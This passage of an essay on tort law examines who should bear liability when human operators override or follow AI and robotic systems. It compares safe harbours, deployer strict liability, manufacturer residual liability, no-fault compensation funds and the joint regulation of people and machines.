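Advocates of such protection have mostly sought it for people other than AI supervisors. Legislatures adopted it for roadside rescuers, and the task force that investigated the 2003 blackout wanted it for grid operators who cut power under approved guidelines. The American Medical Association wants protection for physicians who use AI, but it may not cover a physician who rejects the software's advice.

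A safe harbour that covered every good-faith takeover would encourage bad ones. Suppose the system is working well, with a 1% chance of causing the $1 million loss, and a takeover would raise the chance to 3%. An operator who would bear 5% of the loss if they did nothing can save $500 in expected liability by taking over, even though this raises the total expected loss by $20,000. The problem becomes more important as machines improve. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, argue that robots already outperform people in most situations where they are used, and that their decisions are so opaque that operators are often unwise to second-guess them.

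The usual reply, to protect only reasonable overrides, may change the legal standard very little, because negligence law already excuses an operator who acted reasonably. The value of such a safe harbour would come from procedure. A legislature could require the claimant to prove that the operator had no reasonable grounds for intervening, or let a judge dismiss weak claims before trial. It could also list situations in which an override is always reasonable, as the task force wanted for load shedding. These changes would spare careful operators from having to prove that they were right, without protecting a surgeon who stopped a robot out of irritation.

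An immunity that also protected the employer could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue. The legislature could avoid this by protecting only the individual who overrides the system. The employer would still have reason to train staff and to buy a system that people can safely stop, because it could still be sued. The system's maker would face more claims, since patients who could not sue the individual would look harder for a defect.

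Protecting only overrides would also leave out people whom the public blames whether they override a system or follow it. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People accuse them of ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. A rule that required the same proof of unreasonableness for either choice would fit their position better.

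### Making the deployer pay

A second reform would move liability to the organisation that chose the system and employs the operator. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance for those who control and benefit from the operation of high-risk AI. The Commission's 2022 proposal based liability on fault instead.

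In the example, a deployer that paid for every accident would want its employee to take over, because it would expect to lose $100,000 if the employee did and $300,000 if the employee did nothing. It would also have reason to pay for training, better displays and enough staff, which an individual operator can't buy. Vicarious liability already has some of these effects, but the claimant must first prove that an employee was at fault. Strict liability would remove that requirement, and with it much of the reason to look for a human mistake.

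An operator who doesn't have to pay damages might watch less carefully. Employers can respond by supervising and disciplining their staff, but discipline can also discourage overrides. Managers notice an override that went wrong more easily than a failure to override. If a hospital punishes only overrides that went wrong, its surgeons will still hesitate to step in. The blackout task force saw this risk, so it asked for protection from retaliation as well as from lawsuits.

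Deployers also have limited power over the quality of the systems they buy. A large hospital group might make a vendor share the cost of errors, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the vendor's contract. The vendor would then save money by releasing a worse system, while the clinic paid for its errors.

### Making the manufacturer pay

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, wants to move liability to the people who select an AI system's data and who design, train and test the system. Tschider argues that companies can use a human supervisor as a liability shield, because blaming the supervisor prevents a real examination of an unsafe product. Contracts further protect companies by making customers responsible for supervising systems they do not understand.

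The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would instead protect AI developers. It would shield them from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers disclose enough about how the products work. The professionals would remain responsible for using the advice carefully. The disclosures might give them better information, but the bill would make them even more obvious defendants.

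#### Paying for whatever nobody did carelessly

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule they call *manufacturer residual liability*. A careless operator pays for the harm, a careless victim bears their own loss, and the manufacturer pays whenever both were careful. This goes beyond product liability because the manufacturer pays even if the robot had no defect. If the operator and the victim were both careless, ordinary negligence rules decide how they share the loss.

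Their model adds up everything that accidents cost society:

total cost = (w × z ÷ r) × p × L + (w × x) + (z × y) + r.

The first term is the expected loss from accidents. In it, w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does the activity that exposes them to it, and r is what the manufacturer spends on making the robot, including safety research. L is the size of the loss, and p reflects the chance of an accident, which falls as the operator or the victim takes more care. The other terms are the costs of the operator's care (x per use), the victim's care (y) and the manufacturer's spending.

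A manufacturer that must pay for accidents nobody caused carelessly will try to minimise the sum of its safety spending and those accident losses. Suppose that spending $1 million would leave expected losses of $4 million. In this model, spending $2 million would cut the losses to $2 million, and spending $4 million would cut them to $1 million. The totals are $5 million, $4 million and $5 million, so spending $2 million is best for both the manufacturer and society. If the manufacturer did not have to pay for any accident losses, it would not have this reason to invest in safety.

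Careful operators do not pay for accidents, so they may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues would address this with a fee for each use. If each operation with a surgical robot adds $200 to expected losses, the manufacturer can charge the hospital $200 per operation, since the robot can count its uses. Safer robots would have lower fees, so hospitals that perform many operations would have the most reason to upgrade.

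This rule looks attractive to someone deciding whether to override. If an accident follows, the manufacturer pays if the operator acted reasonably, whether they took over or left the machine alone. The operator pays if they acted unreasonably. The manufacturer has less reason to make overriding difficult than it would if every takeover released it from liability, because it would also pay for accidents that a better override could have prevented.

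All of this depends on courts correctly identifying careless operators. The model assumes that operators can take more care and that more care always makes an accident less likely. That is true of maintaining a robot but not of intervening, since a surgeon who intervenes more often may do more harm. The model also does not separate the surgeon from the hospital or include operators' aversion to risk, which the paper leaves for later research. A surgeon who fears that a court will mistake a reasonable override for a careless one could still hesitate, especially if liable for the whole loss.

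Manufacturers would also have a strong motive to prove that operators were careless, because this would release them from liability. Guerra and colleagues see this as an advantage, since they expect manufacturers to install cameras and decision logs that would make carelessness easier to detect. The same records could clear a careful operator, but only if the operator can get them and they cover the machine's errors as thoroughly as the human's. A legislature that adopted the rule would need to give both sides access to the data.

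Nobody has tried this rule, and its authors call their account of how it would work theoretical. In *Liability or no liability?*, Parisi has since explored shifting losses to third parties in other kinds of accident.

#### When the software meets something new

In *Automatorts*, a preliminary draft, Talley (2019) also examines the maker's incentives, but the human is a possible victim, such as a pedestrian, rather than a supervisor. In the model, the self-driving car perfectly handles every situation its designers anticipated. In any other situation, it does nothing useful to avoid a crash, and the pedestrian must take all the care.

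Such a car is not automatically better than a human driver. Suppose an encounter with a human driver costs society $6 on average in accidents and precautions, while an encounter with a car in a situation it can't handle costs $10. Even ignoring design costs, the car must handle more than 40% of situations to be an improvement, because at exactly 40% the average cost is 60% of $10, or $6.

If victims bear all losses, the maker in this model spends nothing on widening the range of situations the car can handle. If the maker always pays, even when the victim was careless, pedestrians take no care and the maker spends too much to make up for it. Rules that require reasonable care from both work best, though Talley finds that ordinary damages can be too low.

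A maker counts the damages it expects to pay but not the trouble other people take to stay out of the car's way. Suppose this trouble costs a pedestrian $1 per encounter, and each encounter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. Adding $10,000 to the damages for each accident would make a negligent maker take that cost into account.

Talley leaves human monitors for later work, but the point about damages plausibly extends to them. Constant attention also burdens a safety driver, and a maker that doesn't pay for that burden has less reason to build a car that needs less watching. The rest of the analysis is harder to apply to monitors, because Talley's simplest case assumes a pedestrian who can tell whether the car has interpreted the situation correctly. An operator who could tell that would almost always know when to override, so the case leaves out the difficult situations, in which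 nobody can tell.

#### The case against making manufacturers pay

Htin argues that strict liability would make innovation more expensive and could stifle open-source development, because developers would pay for misuse they could neither foresee nor control. Htin also thinks strict liability is poorly suited to systems that change after release, since a test for defects applies to a system at one moment, while negligence law can require continuous monitoring.

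Guerra and colleagues have a partial answer. Their rule keeps the operator liable for careless misuse and rewards manufacturers for continuing to update their robots. But someone who gives software away collects no usage fees to pay for accidents. The new EU directive addresses this by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The manufacturer may also have gone out of business, so the rule would need compulsory insurance to guarantee that victims are paid.

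### Paying victims without finding fault

A fund could compensate injured people without asking whether the operator, the deployer or the maker was to blame. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed such a scheme for highly automated cars in 2019. Manufacturers would pay for injuries arising from the cars' operation, and victims would give up most of their rights to sue. (Talley uses "no fault" for something quite different, a rule under which the victim simply bears the loss.)

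Workers' compensation already covers many accidents with industrial robots in a similar way. Guerra and colleagues note that American workers hurt by a robot on the job usually receive it and cannot sue their employer, though many states make an exception if the employer meant to cause injury. If a worker stops a robot arm at the wrong moment and a coworker is hurt, the coworker can claim compensation whether or not stopping the arm was sensible.

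If a no-fault fund compensated injured people, operators would have no reason to fear damages, but they would also have less financial reason to pay attention. Makers and deployers would have less financial reason to be careful too if everyone paid the same contribution. The answer is to charge more to companies whose systems cause more injuries, and to keep licensing and criminal penalties for the worst conduct. A hospital with a poor record would then pay more even if nobody had proved which surgeon was at fault. But small deployers have few accidents, so chance would strongly affect any price based on their records.

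Compensation funds often pay less than a court would award, and their administrators still have to decide what caused an injury. That is simple enough when a car hits a pedestrian, but it is harder when a patient dies after a doctor rejects an AI's advice, because the disease may have caused the death.

Steven Shavell has proposed that those responsible for automated vehicles pay damages to the state. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would then have little reason to sue, so the payments might never happen. A compensation fund avoids this difficulty because victims must report their injuries to get paid.

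### Regulating the human and the machine together

Changing who pays won't help an operator who can't tell that the machine is failing. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often respond to a weakness in an algorithm by adding a person, without checking whether the combination works. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person creates new problems, such as inattention and confused handovers. More than forty American government policies already require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

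Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to first state what job the person overseeing the system is meant to do. Someone who is there to correct errors needs information, time and the power to act. Slowing a decision down calls for a different design, and someone who is there mainly to take responsibility may be unable to prevent anything. A court that knew which job the operator had could better judge whether a missed intervention was careless. Crootof and colleagues draw lessons from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and treat the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

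Research on disasters supports focusing on the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Asking whether the human or the software failed may then identify a defendant without showing how to prevent the next accident.

Requiring a person to approve each action also makes caution easier, because the operator can block an action by doing nothing, while an operator who only monitors the system must act to stop it. California's Senate Bill 833, as Htin describes it, proposed both real-time monitoring and human approval before AI carries out actions in critical infrastructure. Requiring approval would work poorly in emergencies that a machine must handle in less than a second, and operators who approve hundreds of routine actions a day may develop alert fatigue.

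#### Duties for deployers and developers

Htin turns this approach into a proposal for negligence law, under which deployers would have a duty to design the work around what people can actually do. For instance, a sentencing system might require judges to write down their reasoning before seeing the software's risk score, and then to reconcile any difference. A loan system would have to flag cases unlike those it had learned from. Operators would also practise for failures, so a hospital that never simulated failures of its diagnostic AI could be negligent.

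Developers would have to show that people can oversee their systems. After an unexplained injury, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer proved it had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. Developers and deployers would share a duty to monitor systems after release, and deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. If the database showed that a system often failed in a particular way, ignoring the problem would be harder to defend.

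An operator's lawyer could use these duties to argue that a failed override began with poor training or a missing warning. The operator could still be liable, and a company could formally meet a standard while its staff still struggled to take control. Htin cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow recognised frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so it does not resolve an injured person's negligence claim.

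Better training also has limits. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, people in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe one, even though the robot had already malfunctioned. They had no lawsuit to fear, so legal immunity would not have changed what they did. A deployer that expects its staff to override a machine in an emergency would need to test whether they do.
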